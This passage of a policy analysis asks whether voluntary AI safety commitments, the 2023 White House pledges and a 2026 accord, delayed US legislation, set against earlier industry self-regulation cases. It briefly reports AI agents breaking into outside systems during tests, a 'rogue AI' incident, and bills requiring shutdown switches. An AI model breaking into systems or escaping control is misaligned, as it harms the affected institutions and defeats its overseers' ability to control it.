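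Researchers at the Annenberg Public Policy Center also found that majorities across the political spectrum thought the government had done too little about AI. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* gives the overall share as two in three, from a survey of 1,330 adult citizens. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports an October survey by Harvard's Center for American Political Studies and the Harris Poll in which 74 per cent of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI.

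That 74 per cent is well above the 56 per cent who wanted a federal agency in 2023, but the pollsters and questions were different, so the gap doesn't show that support rose. There is no sign in the polls that three years of promises have reduced public demand for law, though demand might have been higher still without them. If the promises did help to displace a law in the United States, they more likely did so by influencing officials or giving a bill's opponents arguments than by satisfying the public.

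### Four earlier cases

Several industries made promises while a legislature was considering a law, long before AI companies did. All four tests can be applied to their records: stated reasons, a live proposal, public demand, and comparison between governments. Four cases can't establish how often displacement happens, but they show what strong and weak evidence of it looks like.

In July 1974, in the early days of genetic engineering, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to voluntarily postpone certain experiments that spliced genes from one organism into another. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines that forbade some experiments and set containment rules for others. Universities that broke the guidelines could lose their grants, but drug companies spending their own money faced no penalty,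 so the guidelines were voluntary for industry. In 1977 members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills, many of which would have extended the rules to everyone. The Carter administration also wanted a law, and Senator Edward Kennedy's bill for a national regulatory commission cleared committee that summer. Kennedy dropped his bill in September, and Congress passed none of the others.

The case that the guidelines displaced legislation is weak. The bill was a live proposal, but it faltered more than a year after the guidelines appeared, so their arrival doesn't explain the timing. In between, biologists reported that the weakened bacterium most laboratories used was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, and scientific societies lobbied hard with that evidence. Opponents of the bills also argued that the guidelines were adequate, which may have made it easier for legislators to let the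 matter drop. Public alarm faded too, though nobody can separate the effect of the guidelines from that of the reassuring evidence and the absence of accidents. Other governments adopted binding rules after the guidelines appeared, which counts against the idea that the guidelines prevented such rules in general. In early 1977 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where residents had fought over a planned Harvard laboratory, made the NIH guidelines binding on private as well as university laboratories. From 1978, Britain required laboratories to notify the authorities of such work.

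Online privacy provides clearer evidence because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, explained its reasoning in reports to Congress. In 1998 it surveyed about 1,400 websites. Most collected personal information, but only 14 per cent told visitors anything about how they used it. The FTC asked Congress for a law to protect children, and Congress passed one that October. For adults, the FTC gave the industry until the end of the year to show that self-regulation could work. In July 1999 it told Congress that a law was not yet appropriate, citing the industry's progress. By May 2000 a new survey had found that 88 per cent of sites posted some privacy statement, but only 20 per cent at least partly met all four of the FTC's basic standards. The commissioners voted three to two to ask for legislation. Congress debated several bills but passed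 none, and in October 2001 a new chairman, Timothy Muris, said that the agency would concentrate on enforcing existing law.

This evidence is about as direct as possible on the test of stated reasons, because the FTC itself gave self-regulation as its reason to wait. The evidence that self-regulation prevented a law is weaker. It delayed the FTC's request for legislation by about ten months, but Congress did not pass a law even after the FTC asked, so something else must also have stood in the way. The promise of self-regulation could have had a larger effect if the best moment for a bill was 1999, before an election, the collapse of internet shares and the attacks of September 2001 changed the agenda, but nobody can establish that. Public demand apparently didn't fall, since a Business Week/Harris poll in March 2000 found that 57 per cent of Americans wanted the government to pass internet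 privacy laws immediately. The European Union had already adopted a binding data protection directive in 1995, which American companies had to respect when they operated there. The children's law is the most useful comparison because the same Congress passed it in the same year, and self-regulation did not prevent it.

The German industry declaration of 1995 looks most like an explicit bargain. On 10 March, less than three weeks before Berlin hosted the first conference of the parties to the UN climate convention, German business associations promised special efforts to cut their carbon dioxide emissions or energy use per unit of output by up to 20 per cent from 1987 levels by 2005. Total emissions could still rise if production grew. In return, the government put off a planned ordinance that would have obliged companies to use their waste heat, agreed to give the voluntary effort priority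 over new regulation, and promised to seek relief for participating industries if an energy tax was introduced. In 1996 the associations strengthened the promise by moving the base year to 1990 and accepting independent monitoring by an economic research institute, though the new base year let them count reductions from the collapse of East German industry after reunification.

Here officials stated the exchange openly, so the case passes the first test. The government had planned the waste-heat ordinance until industry made its offer, and the ordinance never came into force, so the evidence that the promise displaced it is fairly strong. It is harder to judge whether the promise displaced the tax. A European proposal for a carbon and energy tax had already stalled in 1994, mainly because of British opposition, and the governing coalition in Bonn was divided about acting alone. Public demand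 for a tax does not seem to have faded either, because the coalition of Social Democrats and Greens that won the 1998 election had campaigned for an ecological tax and introduced one in April 1999. Manufacturers paid only a fifth of the new rates. The declaration may have helped them win that discount, but so did the argument that a full tax would drive factories abroad. Denmark combined the two instruments by taxing industry's carbon dioxide from 1993 and, from 1996, offering lower rates to energy-intensive companies that signed binding agreements to save energy.

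The American voluntary climate programmes of the 1990s filled the gap left by the defeat of Clinton's energy tax. The House of Representatives passed the tax in May 1993 by 219 votes to 213, but opposition in the Senate defeated it. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that would exempt developing countries or seriously harm the American economy, and company promises hardly explain such strong opposition. American companies with factories in Europe had to join the European Union's emissions trading system when it opened in 2005, whatever they had promised at home.

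A president did later give voluntary action as one reason for delay. In March 2001 George W. Bush rejected mandatory limits on power plants' carbon dioxide, citing the cost of electricity. In February 2002 he set a goal of reducing emissions per dollar of economic output by 18 per cent over ten years, mostly through voluntary measures, and said that the government would consider doing more if the country was off track in 2012. The refusal again came before the voluntary target, but later opponents of a cap could now argue for waiting until 2012. The House nevertheless passed a cap on emissions in 2009, by 219 votes to 212, but the Senate never voted on it.

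## The 2023 White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 President Biden announced at the White House that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to voluntary commitments on AI. Two months earlier he and Vice President Harris had called in the chief executives of four of the companies to stress that companies were responsible for the safety of their products. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed the commitments in September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

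### What the companies promised

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (July 2023) has eight commitments in three groups. Under "safety", the companies promised to have their own staff and independent experts attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming). The testers were to check whether the models could help with biological or chemical weapons or with hacking, control physical systems, or copy themselves, and whether they were biased. The companies also promised to share information about such dangers with one another and with governments.

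Under "security", the companies promised to protect the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of unreleased models and to reward outsiders who report flaws. The four commitments under "trust" were to label AI-generated sound and images, publish a report on each significant new model, research risks to society such as discrimination, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

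Where the July commitments mention particular models, they cover only those more powerful overall than any model then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Tim Fist, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, pointed out in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that this excluded systems that only equalled GPT-4. A company could therefore have released a rival to GPT-4 without having committed to test it. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead covers models more powerful than the signatory's own best model. Most of the new signatories were well behind the leaders, so the July wording would have required little of them.

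Paul Scharre, Fist's colleague, saw a "gaping hole" in the White House's statement that companies should release model weights only when they intended to and had considered the security risks. Meta released the weights of its Llama 2 model that week, and within a day someone had posted an uncensored version online.

Both versions lapse once regulations "covering substantially the same issues" come into force. The companies accepted in writing that law might replace their promises, but they set no date, and a company that expects the law to be more burdensome than its promises has little reason to want it soon.

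### Why the pledges might have slowed Congress

Lawyers at Morrison Foerster were quick to suggest, in a client note titled *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines*, that the pledges might forestall regulation, with Congress "less inclined to rush" if companies were falling in line on their own. They also thought the pledges might show legislators which rules the industry would support. They believed Congress was still gathering information and was not close to passing a national AI law.

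Reporters at Axios gave a similar warning, writing that ever since Washington began to distrust social media, technology companies had made voluntary promises to head off laws they disliked. Bills on political advertising, online privacy and content moderation had died after companies promised to deal with the problems themselves. One was the Honest Ads Act, which Senator Amy Klobuchar had fought for before the platforms introduced their own transparency measures.

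This history shows why and how companies would use voluntary promises to avoid regulation, but it is weaker evidence that the promises prevented it. The same reporters blamed the failure of social media bills on party disputes, uninterested congressional leaders and intense lobbying. Any of these could have killed the bills even if companies had promised nothing.

The membership of the July group also makes displacement more likely. Fist judged that the seven companies included most of those with the expertise and computing power to build frontier systems. That is close to the near-complete membership that mattered in the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues.

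There was also a respectable argument for preferring pledges to law, though officials who sincerely accepted it could still end up with no law. In ITIF's *Starting With Private Sector Commitments Will Help the US Strike the Right Balance on Managing AI Risks* (2023), Daniel Castro and Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued that governments can create and refine such commitments much faster than laws.

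### What officials and senators said

The officials who obtained the pledges said they also wanted legislation. Biden (2023), in *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*, said that managing the risks would require "some new laws, regulations, and oversight" and promised to work with both parties. The July text describes the commitments as "only a first step" towards binding obligations. In September, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (White House, 2023) called them a bridge to government action and again promised an executive order and bipartisan legislation. However, a president can call for a bill without working to pass it.

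Several senators said the pledges were not enough. Ed Markey called it essential for Congress to legislate further "before it's too late". Richard Blumenthal considered the pledges a sound start but "insufficient without new laws". Amy Klobuchar welcomed them but said Congress still needed to act. Angus King liked the promise to watermark AI-generated content but wanted more.

Mark Warner's response was more mixed. He called the pledges "just the beginning" in *Statement of U.S. Sen. Mark R. Warner on White House Action* (Warner, 2023). He then wrote to Biden asking for broader commitments, while acknowledging that Congress was responsible for making laws. In August, he wrote to companies including Google, suggesting further promises on matters such as sexual images made without consent. At least some of his effort therefore went into improving the promises, although a senator can press for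 laws at the same time.

These reactions are limited evidence of whether the pledges slowed Congress. The senators quoted were all Democrats except King, an independent who caucuses with them, and several were already working on technology bills. If the pledges did slow Congress, they would have done so by reassuring undecided members or the leaders who decide which bills get a vote.

### The order Biden signed and Trump revoked

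Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 is better evidence, because it imposed duties on companies. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing, or intending to develop, the most powerful models. The order based this requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence.

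Companies had to tell the government about their training plans, the ownership and protection of model weights, and the results of red-team tests. Until officials set other thresholds, this requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report them. At that speed, a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in about twelve days.

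The order codified part of what the companies had promised in July, when they pledged to test models and guard weights. Under Section 4.2, the government could now require them to report their test results and security measures. The section did not cover every promise, and it did not let officials stop a release. The officials who negotiated the pledges evidently thought further action was still needed. They had announced in July that they were drafting an order, so they probably meant the pledges to cover the months until it was ready.

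Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It was one of 78 measures he cancelled in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). CIO Dive reported that he had called the requirement to submit safety tests overly burdensome and harmful to innovation. Wang and colleagues note that the companies' commitments remained in place. The commitments outlasted the binding rule that had begun to replace them because a new president could revoke the order alone, while repealing a statute would have taken a vote in Congress.

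### The four tests

No member of Congress is known to have cited the 2023 pledges as a reason not to legislate, though a fuller search of hearings, speeches and local interviews might find an example. By contrast, the Federal Trade Commission openly cited voluntary industry efforts as a reason not to legislate on online privacy.

Some senators argued for caution on other grounds. In a speech on 28 November 2023, printed in the Congressional Record (2023), the Republican John Thune defended a bill he had introduced with Klobuchar, which would have subjected "high-impact" AI applications only to transparency reporting. Thune criticised Biden's order as heavy-handed and did not want to rush into regulation before anyone had a clear idea of what needed regulating, an argument that does not depend on companies having made any commitments.

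In July 2023, Congress was not close to passing any bill that would have required what the companies promised. Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer hoped to pass a comprehensive framework in the "coming months" but was still planning discussions with experts for the autumn. Work in Congress continued after the pledges. According to Akin's *Lawmakers, White House and Industry Continue the Push for AI Regulation*, both chambers were advancing defence bills with AI provisions, and Thune was preparing a measure on AI certification. Congress went on to pass no general law on frontier AI, but nothing in the timing suggests that the pledges were the cause.

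Companies may still have prevented a bill before anyone drafted it. Axios reported that most AI companies had accepted some regulation as inevitable and were approaching lawmakers early to make sure their ideas counted. This suggests that they saw a threat of legislation but also wanted to shape it, so any displacement may have meant a weaker bill.

Two academics who commented at the time described the pledges more as filling a gap than as displacing regulation. In Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech's voluntary AI safety commitments*, the linguist Emily Bender suggested that the White House turned to pledges because a split Congress left it few ways to regulate, and she thought officials wanted to look as if they were doing something. Brandie Nonnecke, then director of a technology policy centre at the University of California, Berkeley, was more favourable, arguing in *Three Reasons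 the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* (2023) that the pledges might be the strongest steps possible in a country where party politics often blocks AI legislation.

Nonnecke pointed out a legal obstacle that the bargaining models leave out. A court had struck down a Maryland law requiring online platforms to publish data about political advertisements, because it compelled speech in breach of the First Amendment. A law making AI companies open their data and models to the public could be struck down for the same reason. In the earlier invented example, a testing law worth 200 had a 0.3 chance of passing, so waiting for it was worth 60. If a court then had an even chance of striking it down, waiting would be worth only 30, and a promise worth 70 would be the better choice if the company kept its word more than 43 per cent of the time. Legal doubt therefore strengthens the case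 for accepting a weak promise. The objection is weaker against a duty to report privately to the government, as in Biden's order.

Public demand for regulation had not collapsed by the August 2023 YouGov survey. Campaigners did not lose interest either, as they would have in the model of Maxwell and colleagues if the commitments had satisfied them. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) called on Congress and regulators to set enforceable rules. Common Dreams quoted a similar demand from the Center for Democracy & Technology, as well as Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, who thought that voluntary efforts helped to show that guardrails would not end innovation. If legislators agreed, the commitments would have made a law easier to pass.

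Comparing governments is a weaker test here than for the Seoul commitments, because the companies made these promises to only one government. The European Union was already negotiating its AI Act in July 2023 and adopted it the next year, but the companies had not made the same promises to the EU. Comparing the president with Congress is more useful. Both heard the same promises from the same companies, but the president imposed reporting duties within about three months, while Congress did not act. This suggests that the difference came from their powers and politics rather than from the promises.

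### Whether the companies kept their word

Even if the pledges displaced no regulation, their value as a stopgap depends on whether companies kept them. Wang and colleagues divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, using their original wording, and scored all 16 signatories on what they had made public by the end of 2024. A company received one point for an indicator if its own documents showed it had kept its promise, and zero otherwise. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on about three-quarters of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

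The average company scored 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, the last to sign, scored 13. The July signatories averaged 69 per cent and the September signatories 45.

| Commitment | Average score in Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Labelling AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Public reports on models | 64% |
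| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Using AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 23% |

The score for labelling is inflated because companies that made no audio or image models received full marks automatically. The eight that did make them averaged 84 per cent, which was still the highest score for any commitment. The score for model weights was the lowest, whether it is taken as 23 per cent or as the 17 per cent in the paper's abstract. The two figures differ because Palantir has no points on that commitment in the text but full marks in the table of scores.

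Some of the lowest scores were for promises that matter most for severe risks. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that their red-teaming had covered every danger on the list, and only they had agreed to share non-public information with the government, through the US AI Safety Institute. By contrast, every company reported its models' capabilities, which also helps sell the models.

A company could score low without having broken a promise. The companies had promised to publish information under only one of the eight commitments, and a company with good security may have sound reasons not to describe it. The researchers also scored each company's flagship model, although the July wording covered only models beyond the frontier of the day. A company could also score well despite gaps in its conduct. Meta received the point for protecting children because of its work with child-protection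 organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The scores also don't measure what the companies would have done without the commitments.

The 53 per cent average is the share of indicators with public proof, and the true rate of compliance could be higher or lower. The average is therefore not enough to conclude that the public lost, even though it is well below the 86 per cent break-even point in the invented testing example.

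The White House created no way to monitor the pledges. After a year, a journalist at MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories about their progress, and six replied. The first comprehensive scores of companies' compliance appeared only in 2025, after Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Until then, legislators who wanted to respond to broken pledges with a bill had no systematic way to find out which companies had broken them.

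## The 2026 White House accord

Joe Biden presented the 2023 pledges as a step towards a law. In September 2026, six AI companies signed new voluntary commitments with Donald Trump, who opposed such a law. Senators were pressing for votes on several AI bills that month, so the new commitments had more legislation to displace than the 2023 pledges did.

### The order of June 2026

The accord was Trump's second voluntary scheme of the year. On 2 June he signed Executive Order 14409. According to OODA Loop's *White House Issues Executive Order Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, its three main parts strengthen the cyber defences of government systems, direct resources towards prosecuting criminal misuse of AI, and set up a voluntary framework for frontier developers to engage with the government before deploying a model.

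The opening section of the White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, attributes American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". The order also prohibits any new mandatory licence or preclearance for releasing a model, according to *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, a summary by the government technology supplier Carahsoft. Trump thus created a voluntary review and ruled out a compulsory one in the same document. The prohibition binds only federal agencies, so Congress can still pass a licensing law.

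The government did not publish the details of the review. In early August officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House to clear up confusion about the rules, according to Nolan (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). That week Senator Mark Warner and four other Democrats wrote a letter complaining of unpredictable oversight and opaque standards (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). In a letter of 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked Trump to publish the framework. Secrecy matters for displacement because legislators cannot judge whether a voluntary scheme makes a bill unnecessary without reading it.

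Some evidence suggests that the order disrupted work on a law. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* described it as "another wrench in the works" for a legislative deal. When the reporters asked the Republican senator Mike Rounds about the path forward, he replied, "Give me a few days back here to put everything together again." But a few days is a short delay, and any surprise from the president might have caused it. The reporters had other reasons to doubt that there would be a deal, including a crowded agenda and the Republican split that had defeated an attempt to override state AI laws the year before.

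### What the six companies signed

The accord dates from 29 September 2026. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Greg Brockman for OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, was giving a speech at a company event that day. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed in 2023, were not among the six.

The document is one page long, and Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of it. Each company promises four "layers of controls and audits":

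- Internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into outside systems.
- An internal team to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator to make its own assessment of the controls.
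- A committee of independent board members to receive reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and to ensure that the company fixes what they find.

The outside audit is the accord's most useful addition. In 2023 the companies promised to let independent experts attack their models, but they did not promise to have anyone check whether their own safeguards worked. In a post reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step" and said the audits should give people more confidence in the technology.

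Confidence in an audit depends on who chooses the auditor and what happens after a bad report. The accord provides for no government-appointed auditor or common testing method, as the Indian newspaper Business Standard pointed out, so each company can choose its own auditor and method. The auditor reports to the company's board, and none of the accord's four layers requires the company to publish the findings or withhold a model it cannot make safe. The Seoul commitments do require companies to withhold such a model in the extreme case.

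Companies also face no penalty for leaving the accord. At a Senate hearing the next day, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal dismissed the pledge as unenforceable because companies could stop being "morally bound" (Krishnan 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). A company that lied about having an auditor might still break the law on deception, but one that dismissed its auditor and said so publicly probably would not.

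Under Glachant's model, the remaining incentive might be weak. In the testing example, the threat of a law gave a company reason to keep any promise that cost less than 27. If a hostile president reduced the chance of that law from 0.3 to 0.05, the figure would fall to 0.9 × 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. An honest audit costing 10 would then no longer be worth buying just to avoid a law, though a company might still pay for one to reassure customers or investors.

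The signatories wrote, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," and added that they were committed to the steps whether or not a law required them. This wording makes a law only a possibility, whereas the 2023 pledges had treated it as the expected next stage. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring likewise concluded in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) that the accord does not support immediate legislation.

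### "Self-policing"

Trump called the accord "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Explaining his trust in the companies, he said their executives did not want anything to go wrong because their companies were at stake, and that they would be "policing each other" (quoted in Common Dreams, *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI*).

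This argument is reasonable for harm that falls on the companies themselves but much weaker for harm to others. If an AI agent shuts down a hospital's computers, the patients suffer most of the harm, and the company faces consequences only if a court, a regulator or its customers impose them. The companies' interest in avoiding disasters had also not stopped AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic from breaking into outside systems during tests that summer. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking.

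The stated reasons for the accord are stronger evidence of displacement than those for the 2023 pledges, because the president offered self-policing as an alternative to regulation. David Sacks, his AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. House Speaker Mike Johnson attended the meeting with the executives and told CNBC that day he hoped any guardrails would be voluntary. His view matters more than most because the Speaker has great influence over which bills reach a vote.

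Trump and Johnson had both opposed regulation before the companies signed the accord, which gave them a better argument for that position. Earlier in September, Trump had written that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". About two weeks before the accord, Johnson had told CNN that federal regulation made little sense because Congress was less qualified than the people building the technology. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) was already reporting on 15 September that consensus was elusive and Trump remained opposed.

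Trump did not want a law, and his opposition was one reason that none had much chance, so the accord did not simply fill a gap in the law. It would have displaced a law only if pressure would otherwise have forced him or his party to accept one. Pressure was higher than usual that month. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported on 15 September that Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. If the accord relieved that pressure, what senators did next should show it.

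### Three blocked bills

On the day the companies signed, Warner asked the Senate to pass his AI Safety Board bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, by unanimous consent, which fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected, Warner's office told a local news site (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

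The Secure AI Development Act, which Warner proposed in July, would have required government testing of the most advanced models before deployment and created a voluntary system for reporting incidents, according to Curi (2026) in *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan*. By mid-September he wanted a more modest law. He told Reuters in *'I'm not a doomer'* that the only thing Congress could get done in the short term was "a set of safety protocols", which he hoped to see in law by the end of the year.

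There is no sign that Cruz relied on the accord, and he had opposed such measures long before it. At an earlier Senate hearing he treated even testing regimes as unnecessary at best and called official guidance documents "something out of Orwell", according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. He set out his own "light-touch" strategy in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*. In 2025 he also led the attempt to stop states from regulating AI (Texas Tribune, 2025). Given this record, he would very probably have objected to Warner's bill even if no company had signed anything.

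Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were among the backers of a bipartisan AI bill that Warner criticised for concentrating on reports after an incident. The accord cannot easily explain why that bill made no progress either, because Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, early on the day of the signing, that the Senate talks had already stalled. Senators who knew the accord was coming might have lost interest in advance, but there is no direct evidence of this.

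Two other objections in the same fortnight suggest that the accord made little difference. On 16 September the Republican John Kennedy sought unanimous consent for a bill requiring developers to install a "kill switch" they could use to shut down an advanced model. Fellow Republican Rand Paul objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul said that Congress should understand the technology better first, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions. He proposed a committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected the idea because it would cause further delay.

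On 30 September, the day after the accord, Cruz blocked a bill from the Republican Marsha Blackburn that would have let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). None of the accord's four layers deals with deepfakes, so it could hardly have substituted for that bill. Republican objections thus blocked three bills, one before the accord, one on the same day and one afterwards.

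The objections are weak evidence of how many senators wanted these laws, because one senator can defeat a request for unanimous consent whatever the majority thinks. Kennedy and Blackburn were Republicans, and other Republicans gave reasons for caution in September that did not depend on a company's promise. Ralph Norman of South Carolina told Reuters that he was for limited government, and Roger Williams of Texas wanted to start by letting the private sector compete.

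Legislators who already wanted a law did not visibly lose interest after the accord. At the hearing on 30 September, the Democrat Andy Kim said voluntary measures were not enough to protect critical infrastructure. In an interview published on 5 October, the Hawaii Democrat Brian Schatz called for safety rules before something "horrifying" happened (Grube 2026, *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*).

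On 8 October the Republican representative Brett Guthrie said he opposed both a moratorium on AI and inaction by Congress. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that he hoped to pass something bipartisan between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. The Democrat Ted Lieu, who also spoke, had joined a Republican in introducing a bill that would require companies to be able to slow or shut down certain AI systems. The accord could still have reassured members who said nothing in public, and their votes would matter if the vote were close.

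### Signatories who wanted rules

Several signatories had called for binding regulation or slower development in September, which complicates the simplest account of displacement, in which companies make promises to avoid a law. OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation on 9 September, according to Reuters. Three days later Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Altman agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, and Musk posted "Dario is right", the Indian news agency ANI reported.

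According to Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026), technology chiefs urged the United Nations to act on 23 September, six days before the signing. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Basu describes Sacks as treating it as "mission accomplished". Advocates and opponents of regulation could therefore both cite Amodei's signature.

The companies' support for a law came with conditions about its content. OpenAI had published its own proposal in June, in the same week as Trump's order. *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists the voluntary commitments that developers had already made to the White House among the "building blocks" of a national system. The plan involves what OpenAI calls "reverse federalism", in which a federal law would codify recent and pending state laws, as Khan (2026) explains in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Voluntary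 commitments would then supply material for the law, and the companies would be able to shape it, since they wrote many of the practices it would make compulsory.

Amodei's condition was that the industry agree on a pace, because rivals may overtake a company that slows down alone. But American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree among themselves to hold back a product. The law firm Crowell & Moring reported that plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to pace development, and its lawyers thought the accord's promise of regular meetings on standards might raise similar concerns. Companies that want to slow down together therefore need government permission or a law that slows them all.

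At the hearing he chaired on 30 September, Hawley criticised executives who called for regulation while backing measures that he said would exempt them from antitrust law, let them collaborate and give them a role in writing the rules. "No to the antitrust exemption. No to them writing the regulations," he said, according to the government-technology news site MeriTalk. He proposed instead to make companies liable for damage done by agents they had designed recklessly, and users liable if they deployed agents recklessly. Under his proposal, prosecutors could also charge a company that knew its agents were capable of crimes and failed to build reasonable safeguards.

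Hawley's suspicion has some basis. Companies that help write a law can make it fit what they already do, which would leave the public with a weaker law. Signatories may also favor a national law because it would bind competitors that had promised nothing. But neither motive shows that the companies wanted no law at all, and an antitrust exemption could be necessary for a real slowdown even if the companies would also profit from it. The exemption would be dangerous without an authority that can check what the companies agree to.

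Hawley's objection also shows how a company's position could slow legislation, since legislators who agree that AI needs binding rules may refuse to support a bill because the industry asked for it. Hawley and OpenAI both wanted a law in September, but he rejected the industry's version and proposed one that its executives had not requested. In December, it was still unclear how much oversight the companies would accept, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

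### The November election

The accord does not seem to have satisfied voters, who elected a new Congress five weeks later. In an NBC exit poll, more than half said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House against 173 for the Republicans, and 56 of the 100 in the Senate.

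The exit poll is weak evidence of demand for a safety law. Its question covered AI and data centres together, and a voter can oppose a data centre because of its effect on electricity bills without caring whether frontier models are audited. Others may have been worried about jobs. The poll also doesn't show which policy voters wanted when they said the issue weighed heavily. The result suggests only that the accord did not remove AI from the campaign.

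The new majorities are even weaker evidence. Voters often turn against the president's party in midterm elections, and only 17 per cent of adults approved of Trump's handling of the cost of living in an AP-NORC poll that Belmore's news site carried on 1 October. More direct evidence on AI comes from another AP-NORC poll, in September, in which 64 per cent of Americans said the technology was developing "too fast". But people who hold that view could have welcomed either a law or a voluntary slowdown.

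The election did, however, increase the threat of legislation. In the testing example, if it raised the chance of a law after a breach from 0.05 to 0.2, the expected punishment would rise from 4.5 to 18, and the audit costing 10 would be worth keeping. The threat is still limited, because Democrats will need Republican votes, and probably Trump's signature, to pass any AI law in the new Congress. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House.

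The FRONTIER Act is the best place to look for the accord's influence on legislation. Crowell & Moring noted that the House bill already shared many of the accord's principles, such as internal risk management and independent evaluation. After the election, its Democratic author, Lori Trahan, was reworking it, according to a Politico report summarised by Lau and colleagues. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict, expand safety incident reporting, and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes. The bill was becoming stricter after the accord, but the change of majority is a more likely reason than anything the companies had signed.

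The Associated Press reported that by 4 December Congress had still not agreed on which ideas to include in a final bill, or whether a federal law should override state laws. On 4 October Trump had announced another review, by a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials who were to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Their report is due around the start of February 2027, a month after the new Congress takes office, which gives any member who wants to wait an official reason to do so.

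## Other explanations for the absence of a federal AI law

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no general law on frontier AI. Its members had many reasons to stop a bill, and many ways to do so, that were unrelated to companies' voluntary commitments. If those obstacles were enough to prevent a law, the commitments only filled a gap that would have existed without them.

### Congress rarely passes technology law

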